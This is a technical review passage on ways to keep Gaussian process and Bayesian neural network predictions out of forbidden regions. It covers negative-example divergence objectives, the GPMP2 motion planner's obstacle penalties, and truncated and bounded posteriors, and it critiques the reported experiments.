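Even if the model could predict any mean and standard deviation at x̄, a large KL divergence would not guarantee a safe prediction. The table compares five predictions for an obstacle at ȳ = 0 with σneg = 0.1. Its third column gives the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(q‖p).

| Prediction at x̄ | KL(p‖q), used by GP-ND | KL(q‖p) | Chance of a value within 0.2 of ȳ |
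|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 1, deviation 0.1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | almost 0 |
| Mean 0.9, deviation 0.1 | 40.5 | 40.5 | almost 0 |
| Mean 0, deviation 1 | 47.2 | 1.8 | 16% |
| Mean 0, deviation 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| Mean 0, deviation 0.01 | 1.8 | 47.2 | almost 100% |

The formula adds variance to squared distance, so a vague prediction centred on the obstacle scores 47.2, nearly as much as a confident prediction one unit away. It scores higher than a confident prediction 0.9 units away, although it lands within 0.2 of the obstacle 16% of the time and the confident one almost never does. Most of GP-ND's reward can therefore come from making the model less certain.

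The last row shows a smaller fault. A prediction that is almost certain to hit the obstacle has a higher divergence than a less certain one, because a very narrow p also differs from q. Training gains from narrowing p only when positive pairs or the kernel prevent the mean from moving away and the variance from growing.

Shrivastava chose KL(p‖q) to keep q as the fixed reference. Reversing the divergence would only replace one fault with another. KL(q‖p) is large when the model gives low probability density to the values around ȳ, which seems closer to the goal, and it ranks the vague prediction far below the two confident ones that miss the obstacle. But it also gives near-certainty at ȳ a score of 47.2.

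A larger width σneg weakens the repulsion, but a modeller might still choose one for a larger table, because Shrivastava describes σneg as the spread of a negative pair's influence. For a prediction with standard deviation σ = 0.1, moving the mean from ȳ to a distance of 1 raises the divergence from 0 to 50 when σneg is 0.1, but only from 2.90 to 2.96 when σneg is 3. The divergence is also smallest when σ equals σneg, so with σneg = 3, making any prediction with a standard deviation well under 3 more certain increases the divergence, which the objective rewards. Shrivastava saw the weaker repulsion in experiments and recommends small values. With small values, a large table needs several negative pairs spread over it.

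For a measured function, a negative example also distorts predictions at inputs that nobody marked. In the earlier reactor example, which has a single test at setting 0, suppose the engineer again enters −0.5 at setting 1 as a value to avoid. The divergence is 66, 90 and 105 for length scales of 0.5, 1 and 2, so the negative pair pushes the length scale up. Moving from ℓ = 1 to ℓ = 2 lowers the reported risk of overheating from 22% to 3% at setting 1, and from 45% to 22% at setting 2, which the engineer never mentioned.

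### Sparse models

Large data sets require approximations, which could make the effect of negative pairs more local. The scalable variational Gaussian process (SVGP) summarises the data with a limited number of inducing points at locations Z and describes the function values there by a normal distribution with mean m and covariance S. Training adjusts m, S and Z together with θ to raise a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. In *Parametric Gaussian Process Regressors*, Jankowiak, Pleiss and Gardner (2019) use the same kind of parameters in a method called PPGPR, but fit the predictive distribution directly to the data. Shrivastava adds negative pairs to both methods by replacing the marginal likelihood in the alternating algorithm with each method's objective.

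The predicted mean is a weighted sum of the elements of m, so changing one element can change the mean mainly around one inducing point. Whether GP-ND uses this depends on the implementation. The printed algorithm lists only the kernel parameters θ for updating. Following it literally would leave m, S and Z out of the second update, while passing all the model's parameters to the optimiser would include them.

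Including negative examples in the objective does not necessarily move the path. In the earlier example, the datum is f(0) = 1 and the obstacle is at (1, 0.6), with inducing points at 0 and 1, η = ℓ = 1, w = 3 and σneg = 0.1. If training minimises the combined objective over the mean and variance at x = 1, the standard deviation rises from 0.80 to about 2.1, but the mean moves only from 0.607 to about 0.65, so the path still goes through the obstacle. A draw from the model now lands within 0.2 of the obstacle's centre about 8% of the time instead of 20%, but only because the distribution is so much wider. Extra variance is rewarded as much as an equal amount of squared distance, and it reduces the lower bound less because the bound also contains an entropy term that favours wide distributions.

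The PPGPR objective may penalise added variance even less. Where there are no positive pairs near an obstacle, only a regularisation term constrains m and S, and Jankowiak and colleagues found that small weights on this term worked best for most data sets.

### The driving scene

Shrivastava tested avoidance in one simulated scene of a car driving along a forest road with roadblocks. The model takes the car's current location as input and predicts the next one. It learned from 250 observed positions and 10 negative pairs, with w = 3 and σneg = 0.1. Shrivastava compared it with an ordinary GP and the leveraged GP with its negative examples at full strength. All three models had a constant prior mean and a squared-exponential kernel and trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data).

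The evidence is a figure in which the ordinary GP follows the road loosely. The leveraged GP keeps away from the negative pairs but sometimes leaves the road, as expected from its reflected targets. GP-ND follows the markers more closely and avoids all ten roadblocks. Shrivastava concludes that GP-ND is the better choice for safety-critical navigation, but doesn't report a collision rate, distances to the roadblocks or results from other scenes.

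If these models were exact GPs, the ordinary GP and GP-ND differed only in the settings of the same few hyperparameters. If the observed positions already led around the roadblocks, fitting them more closely would also have improved avoidance. An ordinary GP with a shorter length scale might then have done as well as GP-ND, and would have been a useful baseline.

A negative pair rules out only one move from one place, because its input is the current location and its output is the next one. A car can approach the same roadblock from other places, and these need their own negative pairs.

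Four versions of the figure vary w and σneg. Lowering w from 3 to 0.1 weakens the influence of the negative pairs, and so does raising σneg from 0.1 to 3.

### Shuffled labels as negative pairs

The larger tests used six public data sets of 1,599 to 434,874 points. They cover the quality of red and white wines, aircraft control (Elevators), protein structure, life insurance risk (Prudential) and road elevation (3DRoad). None of them has forbidden values, so Shrivastava created 200 negative pairs for each by shuffling the labels, so that an input from one row received the output of another. The models trained for 400 epochs, and the sparse ones had 1,000 inducing points.

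GP-ND improved the negative log likelihood on held-out data by about 0.2 nats per point for both the exact GP and SVGP, averaged over ten random splits. This means it gave the true values a probability density about 22% higher. The prediction error also fell faster and further during training. These scores measure how well the models predict ordinary data, not how often a prediction comes close to a value that the model should avoid, so they are not evidence of safety.

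Shuffled labels make strange negative examples. A wrong label can be very close to the right one. If the labels are normally distributed, about 11% of random pairs differ by less than 0.2 standard deviations, so roughly 22 of the 200 negative pairs would push the model away from a nearly correct answer. The other pairs contain little information about the function, since a random label depends only on the overall spread of the outputs. For labels with mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared distance between a prediction μ and a shuffled label is μ² + 1, so the training term rewards predictions that are uncertain or far from the overall mean, regardless of the true label.

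This could still improve the scores. Jankowiak and colleagues report that sparse GPs often badly understate their uncertainty. A model whose stated standard deviations are a third too small loses about 0.2 nats per point, so wider predictive distributions alone could produce a gain of the size Shrivastava found. Wider distributions could not explain the lower prediction error, which depends only on the mean.

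A gain this large is puzzling for exact GPs. With w = 3, even a thousandfold increase in the divergence lowers the objective by only 21, which is 0.013 nats per point for 1,599 points and 0.00005 for 434,874. At the minimum of the printed objective, GP-ND must therefore fit the training data almost exactly as well as the best ordinary GP, and a difference of 0.2 nats on new data would be surprising. Perhaps the software averaged the log likelihood, which would give the negative pairs far more weight, or the baselines had not reached their best hyperparameters. The alternating algorithm also updates θ twice per round, which gives GP-ND an advantage when the methods are compared by number of epochs.

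Doubts about baselines are common in this field. In *Recommendations for Baselines and Benchmarking Approximate Gaussian Processes*, Ober, Artemev and colleagues (2024) note that papers often report different results for the same method, partly because they constrain it differently. They also warn that gradient-based training of an exact GP may miss the best hyperparameters. Scores for the same baselines on Elevators and Protein differ by up to about 0.15 nats between *Variational Elliptical Processes* (2023) and the work of Jankowiak and colleagues. Chance in the data splits is a less likely explanation for Shrivastava's gain, because the SVGP scores in *Variational Elliptical Processes* varied by only about 0.01 nats between splits on these two data sets.

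Changing the training method can bring a larger gain without negative examples. PPGPR beat the strongest competing sparse method by an average of about 0.35 nats across twelve data sets. GP-ND appears to have no independent replications or published replies, so nobody has yet tested which of these explanations is right.

### Running time

Shrivastava measured how much time the negative pairs added to 50 epochs of training, averaged over ten runs:

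| Data set | Points | Added time, exact GP | Added time, SVGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality, red | 1,599 | 0.021 s | 3.1 s |
| Wine quality, white | 4,898 | 0.040 s | 3.7 s |
| Elevators | 16,599 | 5 s | 34 s |
| Protein | 45,730 | 50 s | 37 s |
| Prudential | 59,381 | 1.2 s | 34 s |
| 3DRoad | 434,874 | 2,208 s | 292 s |

The largest figure, 37 minutes, may still be a modest addition to training time, since Wang and colleagues needed hours on eight graphics processors to train exact GPs with around 100,000 points. But the table does not include total training times, so the relative increase is unclear.

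Shrivastava links the small increase in time for Prudential to its discrete labels. Any such effect would have to be indirect, because the kernel matrix depends on the labels only through the fitted hyperparameters. The software solves the equations iteratively, and Wang and colleagues note that the number of steps depends on the properties of the kernel matrix. This could explain why Prudential added so much less time than the smaller Protein set.

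The paper also argues that GP-ND scales better than the leveraged kernel because negative pairs do not enlarge the covariance matrix. With a direct solver, adding 200 negative examples to 1,599 positive ones increases the leveraged kernel's computation by about 42%. But GP-ND changes θ between its two updates, so it must factorise the matrix twice in each round, which roughly doubles the computation. By this estimate, GP-ND needs less computation than the leveraged kernel only when there is more than about one negative example for every four positive ones.

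## Obstacles as penalties in the likelihood or the prior

GP-ND and the leveraged kernel both leave the posterior an ordinary GP. A more direct approach keeps the prior and the data and adds a factor that is close to 1 for functions that stay out of the forbidden region and small for functions that enter it:

p(f | data, constraint) ∝ p(f) · p(data | f) · exp(−penalty(f))

The last factor can be treated as the likelihood of an imaginary observation, "no collision", or as part of the prior. The product is the same either way. The constraint is soft because every function that was possible before the penalty remains possible afterwards.

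### How far a penalty can move a probability

Suppose the penalty is a constant c for functions that enter the region and zero for all others. If the chance of a violation was v before the penalty, it becomes

v e⁻ᶜ / (v e⁻ᶜ + 1 − v)

This means that the penalty multiplies the odds of a violation by e⁻ᶜ.

| Chance of violation before | After a factor of e⁻³ | After a factor of e⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
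| 22% | 1.4% | 0.001% |
| 30% | 2.1% | 0.002% |
| 99% | 83% | 0.4% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 31% |

Multiplying the odds of violation by e⁻³, or about 0.05, cuts a 30% chance to about 2% but a 99% chance only to 83%. Strong data can override the penalty because each independent observation multiplies the odds again, while the penalty is applied only once.

For a measured function, it is an advantage that data can outweigh the penalty. In the reactor example, a penalty of 3 on negative safety margins lowers the reported risk of overheating at setting 1 from 22% to 1.4%. If a test at setting 1 then measures a margin of −0.5, with a noise standard deviation of 0.2, the reported risk rises to 98.7% without the penalty and to about 80% with it, which is still high enough to serve as a warning. A planned path is different, because no evidence could make it acceptable to drive through a table, so the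 plan has failed if anything outweighs the penalty.

### The GPMP2 planner

GPMP2, the planner that Mukadam and colleagues developed for robot arms, uses a penalty of this kind. Its GP prior describes the arm's joint angles and velocities as functions of time. Velocity is constant in this prior except for white noise in the acceleration, so abrupt changes of speed or direction are improbable, and the most probable path without obstacles runs straight from start to goal at a steady speed. GPMP2 treats the goal as an ordinary observation with very little noise.

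This choice of prior also makes the computation fast. The inverse of the covariance matrix has nonzero blocks only for neighbouring times, so the planner can compute the arm's state at any moment from the stored states just before and after it. In the tests, it stored 11 states and checked 61 or 101 for collisions.

The obstacle factor takes four steps:

1. Cover the robot's body with spheres.
2. For each sphere, look up the signed distance d to the nearest obstacle surface in a precomputed grid. The distance is negative inside an obstacle.
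3. Turn it into a cost, c(d) = ε − d if d ≤ ε and zero otherwise, where ε is a safety margin. This function is called a hinge.
4. Multiply the path's probability by exp(−½ c(d)²/σ²) for every sphere at every checked time.

A smaller σ makes the penalty stricter. For the WAM, one of the arms, the team used ε = 0.2 m and σ = 0.02 m. With these values, the penalty multiplies the probability by e⁻³·¹ for a sphere 15 cm from an obstacle and by e⁻⁵⁰ for a sphere that touches it.

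The most probable path θ minimises the negative logarithm of the whole product,

½ (θ − μ)ᵀK⁻¹(θ − μ) + ½ Σ c²/σ²

where μ is the prior mean and K the prior covariance matrix. GPMP2 starts from a straight line, replaces each obstacle cost by a linear approximation, solves the resulting equations and repeats until the path stops changing.

In the running example with f(0) = 1, suppose a table fills the heights from 0.4 to 0.8 at x = 1, where the unassisted curve passes through 0.607, and let ε = 0.1. With σ = 0.02, the sum has two minima, one above the table at 0.90 and one below it at 0.30. With σ = 1, the path settles at 0.72, inside the table. The margin ε is essential. With ε = 0, both minima lie inside the table for every positive σ, because a squared penalty has no slope at the table's surface, where the prior still pulls the path inwards.

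The penalty also acts locally, so it can solve the two-table layout where GP-ND failed. With a small σ and ε = 0.1, the path passes at a height of 0.68 over the table at x = 1, whose top is at 0.5, and at a height of 0.40 under the table at x = −1, whose underside is also at 0.5.

The same factor is still in use. *CAST* applies it to construction robots, and also penalises parts of the robot for coming too close to each other.

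### Success rates and tuning

Mukadam and colleagues compared GPMP2 with other planners on 24 problems for the WAM arm and 198 for the right arm of a PR2 robot. Like GPMP2, CHOMP adds an obstacle penalty to a smoothness cost. TrajOpt treats obstacles as constraints, and RRT-Connect searches by growing trees of random collision-free motions. Each planner had up to ten seconds per problem, and the average times include only successful runs.

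| Planner | WAM success | WAM time | PR2 success | PR2 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPMP2, 11 stored states | 91.7% | 0.121 s | 79.3% | 0.11 s |
| GPMP2, all states stored | 100% | 0.384 s | 78.8% | 0.196 s |
| TrajOpt, 101 or 61 states | 91.7% | 0.313 s | 68.7% | 0.958 s |
| CHOMP | 75% | 0.695 s | 59.1% | 2.38 s |
| RRT-Connect | 91.7% | 1.87 s | 82.3% | 3.02 s |

The speed advantage is clear, but the differences in success between the best planners are small, and the team tuned every method to each data set. GPMP2 with 11 stored states still failed on 41 of the 198 PR2 problems. It always finished well within the time limit, so a longer limit would not have helped.

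Results depend heavily on σ. Mukadam and colleagues recommend values from 0.001 to 0.02 and show a PR2 arm hitting a shelf when σ is too large. *Differentiable Gaussian Process Motion Planning* (2019) describes the need to set such parameters as a practical limitation of GPMP2. *Collision-free Motion Generation Based on Stochastic Optimization and Composite Signed Distance Field* (2023) reports a two-dimensional test in which one penalty setting gave a safe path with a long detour and another gave a path that collided.

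Checking the path at more states also strengthens the penalty, because each checked state adds another obstacle factor while the prior stays the same.

Planners with other priors have the same weakness. *FOCI* (2025), which plans through scenes reconstructed from camera images, adds an obstacle cost to a cost on jerk, the rate of change of acceleration. On longer trajectories the jerk cost can outweigh the obstacle cost, and the planner then occasionally returns a trajectory that collides with an obstacle.

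### Stuck on the wrong route

Mukadam and colleagues attribute all of GPMP2's failures to infeasible local minima, paths that collide but that no small change would improve. *Robust Real-time UAV Replanning Using Guided Gradient-based Optimization and Topological Paths* (2019) explains how these minima arise. The distance field gives the direction to the nearest surface at each point on the path. When a path cuts through an obstacle, this direction can flip partway along, so that one stretch is pushed left and the next right, and neither can leave the obstacle without pulling the other along.

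*Masked Generative Motion Planning with Geometry-Guided Token Search* (Zhuang, Ru and colleagues, 2026) tested planners on 4,000 problems in mazes of C-shaped obstacles. In 70% of the problems, the path had to escape from an enclosure. CHOMP solved 73% of all the problems and TrajOpt 66%, and raising CHOMP's iterations from 10 to 50 made little difference. A new planner that replaces whole stretches of the path with learned alternatives solved 96%. GPMP2 was not tested, but it also improves a path by small steps, and its predecessor GPMP generalises CHOMP.

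Moving obstacles make the problem worse. *Online Motion Planning Over Multiple Homotopy Classes with Gaussian Process Inference* (2019) reports a test in which an obstacle alternately blocks the entrances to a narrow passage. Both GPMP2 and GPMP-GRAPH, an extension that considers many routes at once, mostly failed. The obstacle kept pushing the planned path sideways until the robot had no time or room left to avoid a collision. *RRT-GPMP2* (2024) combines GPMP2 with random tree search, which replans parts of the route through a maze.

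### Walls between the checkpoints

A path can also collide without any penalty if it passes through an obstacle between two checked states. Suppose a sphere of radius r crosses a wall of thickness w at right angles. The penalty applies over a distance of w + 2r + 2ε, where ε is the safety margin, so a sphere that moves further than this between checks can cross the wall without penalty. For a 2 cm wall, a 5 cm radius and an 8 cm margin, the distance is 28 cm. Reducing the margin to let the robot through narrow gaps shortens this distance, which makes collisions easier to miss.

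Optimisers can produce paths that pass every discrete check but collide between checks. *A Differentiable Signed Distance Representation for Continuous Collision Avoidance in Optimization-Based Motion* (2023) reports a thin-wall test in which a planner with discrete checks sent the vehicle through the wall because this took less control effort. According to the paper, this can happen even when the search starts from a path that goes around the obstacles. *Continuous-Time Motion Planning and Steering with Global Convergence* (Amiri, Didari and colleagues, 2026) shows two robots whose paths pass eight checks but collide between them. Its planner uses polynomial paths, which let it test the constraint over the whole time interval.

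### Forbidden outputs for Bayesian neural networks

The same kind of penalty works for other distributions over functions. A Bayesian neural network defines one by putting a probability distribution on its weights, since each draw of the weights gives a function. If the network has one hidden layer, normally distributed weights and a bounded activation function, the distribution over functions approaches a GP as the layer gets wider.

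Yang, Lorch and colleagues (2019), in *Output-Constrained Bayesian Neural Networks*, introduced a prior that penalises weights whose outputs fall in a forbidden region. Yang, Lorch and colleagues (2020), in *Incorporating Interpretable Output Constraints in Bayesian Neural Networks*, developed it further. The region consists of the points (x, y) at which every one of a list of inequalities gᵢ(x, y) ≤ 0 holds. The later version of the prior is

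p(w) · ∏ₜ exp(−γ ∏ᵢ s(gᵢ(xₜ, f_w(xₜ))))

with s(z) = ¼ (tanh(−τ₀z) + 1)(tanh(−τ₁z) + 1)

Here p(w) is the ordinary prior on the weights w, f_w is the network's function, and the xₜ are inputs sampled from the constrained range. The function s is close to 1 when its inequality holds by a clear margin and close to 0 when it fails. With τ₀ = 15 and τ₁ = 2, the first tanh gives the region a sharp edge. The second changes more gradually, which leaves some slope inside the region for an optimiser to follow.

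In one test, the network had to avoid outputs from 1 to 2.5 for inputs between −1 and 1, with γ = 10,000. At a single sampled input, the formula gives a penalty of about 9,100 in the middle of this band, 2,500 at its edge, 190 at 0.1 outside the edge and 0.3 at 0.3 outside. The prior is formally soft, but at the sampled inputs it works almost like a hard constraint with a safety margin.

The posterior had functions on both sides of the band, although nobody had specified that there were two ways past it. A few of the 50 sampled functions still entered the band. Reviewers asked why, and one objected that the method amounted to regularisation with no guarantee on the rate of violations. The team replied that a soft prior leaves a small but positive probability of violations. They also attributed the violations partly to their sampling algorithm, Stein variational gradient descent, which pushes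 the sampled functions apart, and reported that the violations disappeared with 10 functions instead of 50.

The second explanation is more convincing. With penalties in the thousands, an exact posterior would almost never contain a function that enters the band at a sampled input, unless the data strongly favoured it. Functions could also enter between the sampled inputs, where there is no penalty.

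Yang and colleagues suggest discarding any sampled function that breaks the constraint. In a test with 100 functions, this removed 4% of them when the constraint prior used only five sampled inputs, and all of them without the constraint prior. The penalty therefore makes a strict filter practical. *Posterior Regularized Bayesian Neural Network Incorporating Soft and Hard Knowledge Constraints* (2022) criticises the method for needing this filter to guarantee hard constraints, and for having no way to choose the relative weights of different constraints.

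In the main test of forbidden regions on real data, Yang and colleagues predicted people's shoulder angles a sixth of a second ahead, from five recorded reaching movements. They forbade angles outside the range observed in the recordings. This cut the probability of an anatomically impossible prediction on the test data from 18.4% to less than 0.001%. But the test error rose from 7.3 to 12.1, and the test log likelihood fell from 101 to −684. They describe predictive performance as "similar", which these figures contradict.

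### Constraints with and without data nearby

A penalty has the most effect at inputs where no data counteract it. The 2019 paper tested this on hospital records, using the rule that patients with a mean blood pressure below 65 should receive treatment. This is a positive constraint, but because there are only two possible outputs, requiring one is the same as forbidding the other. The researchers trained the networks once with all the patients and once without those to whom the rule applied.

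The constraint cut violations on new patients from 11.7% to 3.9% in one setting, but only from 13.2% to 12.6% in the other. According to the text, the larger reduction came when patients covered by the rule were missing from the training data. The table shows the reverse, but its column labels are probably swapped, because the column with the larger reduction has no violation rate for the training set, as one would expect if that set contained no such patients.

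The 2020 paper repeated the experiment with two other treatment rules, again leaving the patients those rules covered out of the training data. Violations fell from 78.3% to 13.6%, and test accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.6%. The rules came from medical knowledge. If they had been wrong, the training data would have contained no patients whose outcomes could show the error.

A strong enough constraint can also override the data. Yang and colleagues trained a network to reproduce COMPAS, a commercial score of defendants' risk of reoffending, and constrained its predictions to match whether the defendants had reoffended. Without the constraint, the network rated 35.5% of African American defendants and 10.8% of others as high risk. With it, the figures were 33.5% and 30.6%, and agreement with the COMPAS labels fell from 83.7% to 70.8%. The researchers imposed the constraint by fitting a prior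 to it and then narrowing that prior, shrinking its variance parameters by a factor of 30 to 40. They therefore largely decided how much the data could shift the network away from the constraint.

### Losing the closed form

With a hinge or tanh penalty, the standard GP formulas for the posterior mean, variance and marginal likelihood no longer hold. The penalised posterior has no simple normalising constant, so hyperparameters cannot be chosen in the usual way. The probit factors and truncation used for simple bounds also make the posterior non-normal, but they preserve more of the normal distribution's structure.

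Even a correctly computed mean may be useless. With the table again between 0.4 and 0.8, multiplying the probability of heights inside it by e⁻³ and renormalising lowers the chance that f(1) falls inside from 20% to 1.2%, but the mean stays at about 0.61, in the middle of the table. GPMP2 avoids this by returning the most probable path instead of the mean, but it returns only that path, with no measure of how much better it is than the alternatives.

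Recovering the full distribution takes much more computation. For a network with ten hidden units, Yang and colleagues ran 20,000 steps of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate but slow sampling method, to collect 1,000 functions. A faster variational method underestimated the variance, as such approximations often do. *Stochastic Motion Planning as Gaussian Variational Inference* (2023) fits a normal distribution over paths to the same kind of prior and collision factor. This gives a mean and a variance, but a single normal distribution can't represent a route on each side of a table without also giving probability to paths through the table.

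Recent planners use a set of interacting sample paths instead. *Constrained Gaussian Process Motion Planning via Stein Variational Newton Inference* (Li, Pompetzki et al., 2025) combines such a set with explicit constraints and reports an average success rate of 98.57% over 350 tasks. The method handles only equality constraints directly, so inequalities have to be rewritten as equalities by adding "slack" variables.

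Li and Chalvatzaki (2026) argue in *Globalized Constrained Stein Variational Inference for Diverse Feasible Robot Motion Planning* that squared slack variables and penalty terms distort the distribution where a path runs along an obstacle's edge, and can create new local optima there. They give infeasible paths a density of zero and apply linearised constraints to every update of the sample paths. All the paths returned in their five test tasks were feasible.

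## Hard limits on the posterior: bounds and excluded bands

If the penalty for entering a forbidden region grows without limit, it becomes a hard constraint. Functions that enter the region then have probability zero, and no later observation can change that. For a bound such as f(x) ≥ 0, statisticians have several ways to impose this constraint, and softer methods that approximate it. They have far fewer methods for an excluded band.

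### Five ways to impose a bound

The table compares five ways to require f(1) ≥ 0 in the running example with f(0) = 1 and η = ℓ = 1.

| Method | Soft or hard | Where the bound holds | Mean of f(1) | Chance that f(1) < 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | – | – | 0.607 | 22% |
| GP on log f | Hard | Everywhere | 1.37 | 0 |
| Probit virtual point, normal approximation | Soft | Around the chosen points | 0.912 | 6% |
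| Truncation | Hard | At the chosen points | 0.912 | 0 |
| Tent functions with knots at 0 and 1 | Hard | Everywhere between the knots | 0.912 | 0 |
| Hyperparameters fitted under a risk limit | Soft | At the chosen points | 0.894 | 2% |

The simplest method is to have the GP model a transformed version of f. If it models log f, every prediction for f is positive. For a quantity between 0 and 1, Swiler and colleagues describe a similar transformation that uses the inverse of the normal distribution function to map the interval onto the whole number line. The standard formulas still apply to the transformed values, but the prior on f changes. With the same kernel on the logarithmic scale, the mean of f(1) more than doubles, and its 95% interval runs from 0.21 to 4.75. The log transformation also can't handle a measurement of exactly zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

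Virtual points leave the GP on its original scale. The modeller adds imaginary observations at chosen inputs, each with likelihood Φ(f/ν), where Φ is the normal distribution function. This probit factor is close to 1 for positive f and close to 0 for negative f, and a small ν makes the change abrupt. The exact posterior is no longer normal, so *Gaussian Process Regression for Binned Data* approximates it with expectation propagation, which fits a normal distribution by matching means and variances. The fitted distribution restores the tail below zero that the probit factor had removed. In the example, it gives f(1) the right mean but also a 6% chance of being negative, however small ν is.

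Truncation keeps the exact posterior and cuts off the forbidden part. For a single point with posterior mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean after the cut is

μ + σ φ(μ/σ) / Φ(μ/σ)

where φ is the normal density. Cutting at many points gives a truncated multivariate normal. Agrell (2019), in *Gaussian Processes with Linear Operator Inequality Constraints*, extends this to conditions of the form a(x) ≤ Lf(x) ≤ b(x), where L is any linear operation. L can return the function, its slope, its curvature or all three, so limits on height, monotonicity and convexity can share one set of formulas. To make a prediction, the algorithm draws values of Lf at the virtual points from the truncated normal, then treats them as data in the ordinary GP formulas. The limits are hard at the virtual points, apart from a tiny noise term for numerical stability, but the function can break them in between.

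Agrell's formulas also give p(C | Y), the probability of the constraint C under the unconstrained model, given the data Y. In the reactor example, the probability of a nonnegative safety margin at setting 1 is 78% after the first test and drops to 1.3% after the noisy reading of −0.5. Under the truncated model, the risk of overheating is still zero, as it would be after any measurement. Anyone who imposes a hard constraint on a measured function should therefore report p(C | Y) next to the constrained prediction.

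The main difficulty with truncation is sampling. A simple sampler draws from the ordinary posterior and discards every draw that breaks the constraint. If 30 virtual points each had an independent 78% chance of passing, fewer than one draw in 1,500 would survive. Correlations between the points raise that share, but rejection still becomes impractical as points accumulate. Swiler and colleagues report a comparison in which Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was the most efficient alternative. Work on faster methods continues. *Efficient sampling from a multivariate normal distribution* (2025) handles linear equalities and inequalities together, and *Fast Gaussian Processes under Monotonicity Constraints* (2025) deals with functions that may only rise or only fall.

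Virtual points also enlarge the covariance matrix, and points placed close together make it hard to invert because their values are nearly the same. Agrell therefore added points only where a violation was likely, and found that a modest number was usually enough.

### Bounds that hold between the points

A finite basis can extend the bound to every input. Swiler and colleagues describe a method by Maatouk and Bay that builds the function from tent-shaped pieces, each of which peaks at one knot and falls to zero at its neighbours. The function is linear between knots, so if its values at two neighbouring knots are nonnegative, all values between them are too. However, the function is not smooth, and each extra input multiplies the number of knots. With 20 knots per input, two inputs require 400 knots and five require 3.2 million.

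Jensen (2026), in *Positive, monotone, and convex Gaussian process regression with Laplacian eigenfunctions*, keeps the curve smooth. The function is an intercept a₀ plus a sum of sine waves, g(x), whose coefficients are independent normal variables in the prior. For any given set of waves, the function is nonnegative over the whole interval exactly when

a₀ ≥ −min g(x)

so infinitely many conditions reduce to a lower limit on one number. The sampler draws the wave coefficients, giving less weight to draws that need an improbably large a₀, and then draws a₀ from a normal distribution truncated at the limit. With fixed hyperparameters, the density of the wave coefficients has a single peak. The price is a search for the lowest point of g at every step of the sampler. If the search returns a slightly wrong answer, the bound could fail, so Jensen rounds the limit upwards and proves how much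 this can distort the posterior.

### Two studies with opposite effects on uncertainty

The last method in the table, by Pensoneault and colleagues, restricts the hyperparameters. Their margin of two standard deviations allows a violation probability of about 2.2% at each constraint point. In the running example, this requires a length scale of at least 2.12 instead of 1. The lower risk comes entirely from assuming that the function varies more slowly, an assumption that a single observation cannot test.

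They took 7 training points from a positive test function with a peak at 0, a smaller one at 0.5 and values close to zero beyond 0.75. They imposed the limit at 30 equally spaced points and required the mean to pass within 0.03 of every observation. Over the 100 repetitions, the unconstrained mean was often negative over a large share of the test inputs, while the constrained mean rarely was. The paper shows these results in histograms and gives no percentages.

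The 95% intervals also became much narrower, but the constraint makes this almost unavoidable. Near x = 0.8 the true function is about 0.0003, so a model with the correct mean must have a standard deviation below 0.00015 to satisfy the constraint. The narrower intervals are therefore not evidence that the model has learned more about the function.

The 2.2% limit applies to each point separately. Across 30 points, the chance that at least one value is negative could be as high as 66%, or about 49% if the values were independent. To keep that chance below 2.2% whatever the correlations, the mean would have to stay about 3.2 standard deviations above zero at every point. *Blending Physics with Data Using An Efficient Gaussian Process Regression* (Kochan and Yang) keeps the same per-point limit but chooses the constraint points one at a time, each where the posterior variance is highest.

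In the binned-data study, the same bound had the opposite effect on uncertainty. The researchers fitted 8 observations that left a gap between inputs 8 and 18, and placed 53 probit virtual points on a regular grid. The length scale fell from 10.37 to 4.36 because a function that fits the data and stays positive has to bend sharply at both ends of the gap. The middle of the gap is 5 units from the nearest data. Under the paper's kernel, the correlation between two function values that far apart fell from 0.79 to 0.27, so the intervals in the gap widened.

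A more principled approach is to maximise the probability density of the data given the constraint. Swiler and colleagues write its logarithm as

log p(y | C) = log p(y) + log P(C | y) − log P(C)

In the running example, the ordinary likelihood is the same for every length scale. If C is the condition f(1) ≥ 0, the two extra terms add 0.10, 0.44 and 0.66 for length scales of 0.5, 1 and 2, so the constraint favours longer length scales. With many virtual points, both probabilities are integrals that are hard to compute. Swiler and colleagues report that this method can estimate hyperparameters better when data are scarce, and that its advantage should fade as data become dense.

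### True bounds that mislead

A correct bound can make predictions worse. The binned-data study also estimated how many people of each age lived in a small census area, using only totals for ten-year age groups. Counts cannot be negative, but constraining the estimates to be non-negative raised the typical error from 1.604 to 1.690. The share of true values outside the 95% interval rose from 7% to 12%. At the highest level of noise the researchers added to protect privacy, the share was 54% with the constraint and 7% without it.

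Many of the true counts at older ages were zero. Removing all negative functions pushes the mean away from these zeros, and the lower end of the 95% interval tends to fall just above them. This is a general problem for quantities whose true value is at a bound. If a distribution covers only positive numbers, an interval that leaves out 2.5% at each end cannot include zero.

Jensen's analysis of mercury in the air near an Italian geothermal power station has the same feature. It fits a curve to 221 laser measurements, and the mercury concentration is proportional to the curve's slope. At a distance of 503 metres, the ordinary GP gave a mean concentration of −42 nanograms per cubic metre and a 94% probability that the concentration was negative. Requiring the curve never to fall changed the estimate to 11.75, with an interval from 1.10 to 31.23, although the curve hardly changed.

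Concentrations cannot be negative, so the constrained estimate is more sensible. But the link between slope and concentration is an approximation that ignores absorption by other gases. The 94% could be due to chance, since 503 metres is where the estimate was lowest, or it could mean that the approximation fails there. We cannot tell which from the constrained fit alone.

### Why an excluded band is different

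If two functions satisfy a bound, so does every weighted average of them. A set of functions with this property is called convex, and Agrell's conditions always define a convex set. The posterior mean is an average of permitted functions, so it is permitted too, at least wherever the constraint applies. With normal noise and fixed hyperparameters, the truncated posterior also has a single peak and no gaps for a sampler to cross.

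Neither advantage holds when the forbidden values lie between allowed ones. The constrained-GP literature is mostly about convex constraints, so the following results are derived from the truncated normal formulas, not from published experiments on bands.

Suppose a function value is distributed as N(0, 1) and values between −1 and 1 are forbidden. Excluding this band leaves two separate pieces with equal probability. Their means are 1.53 and −1.53, so the overall mean is 0, in the middle of the band, where the density is zero. The variance rises from 1 to 2.53, whereas a one-sided bound always reduces the variance of a normal distribution. The interval within two standard deviations of the mean runs from −3.2 to 3.2 and covers the entire band.

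The problem does not depend on perfect symmetry. The mean of the remaining distribution stays inside the band until the original distribution shifts to about N(0.45, 1), at which point about 80% of the remaining probability lies above the band.

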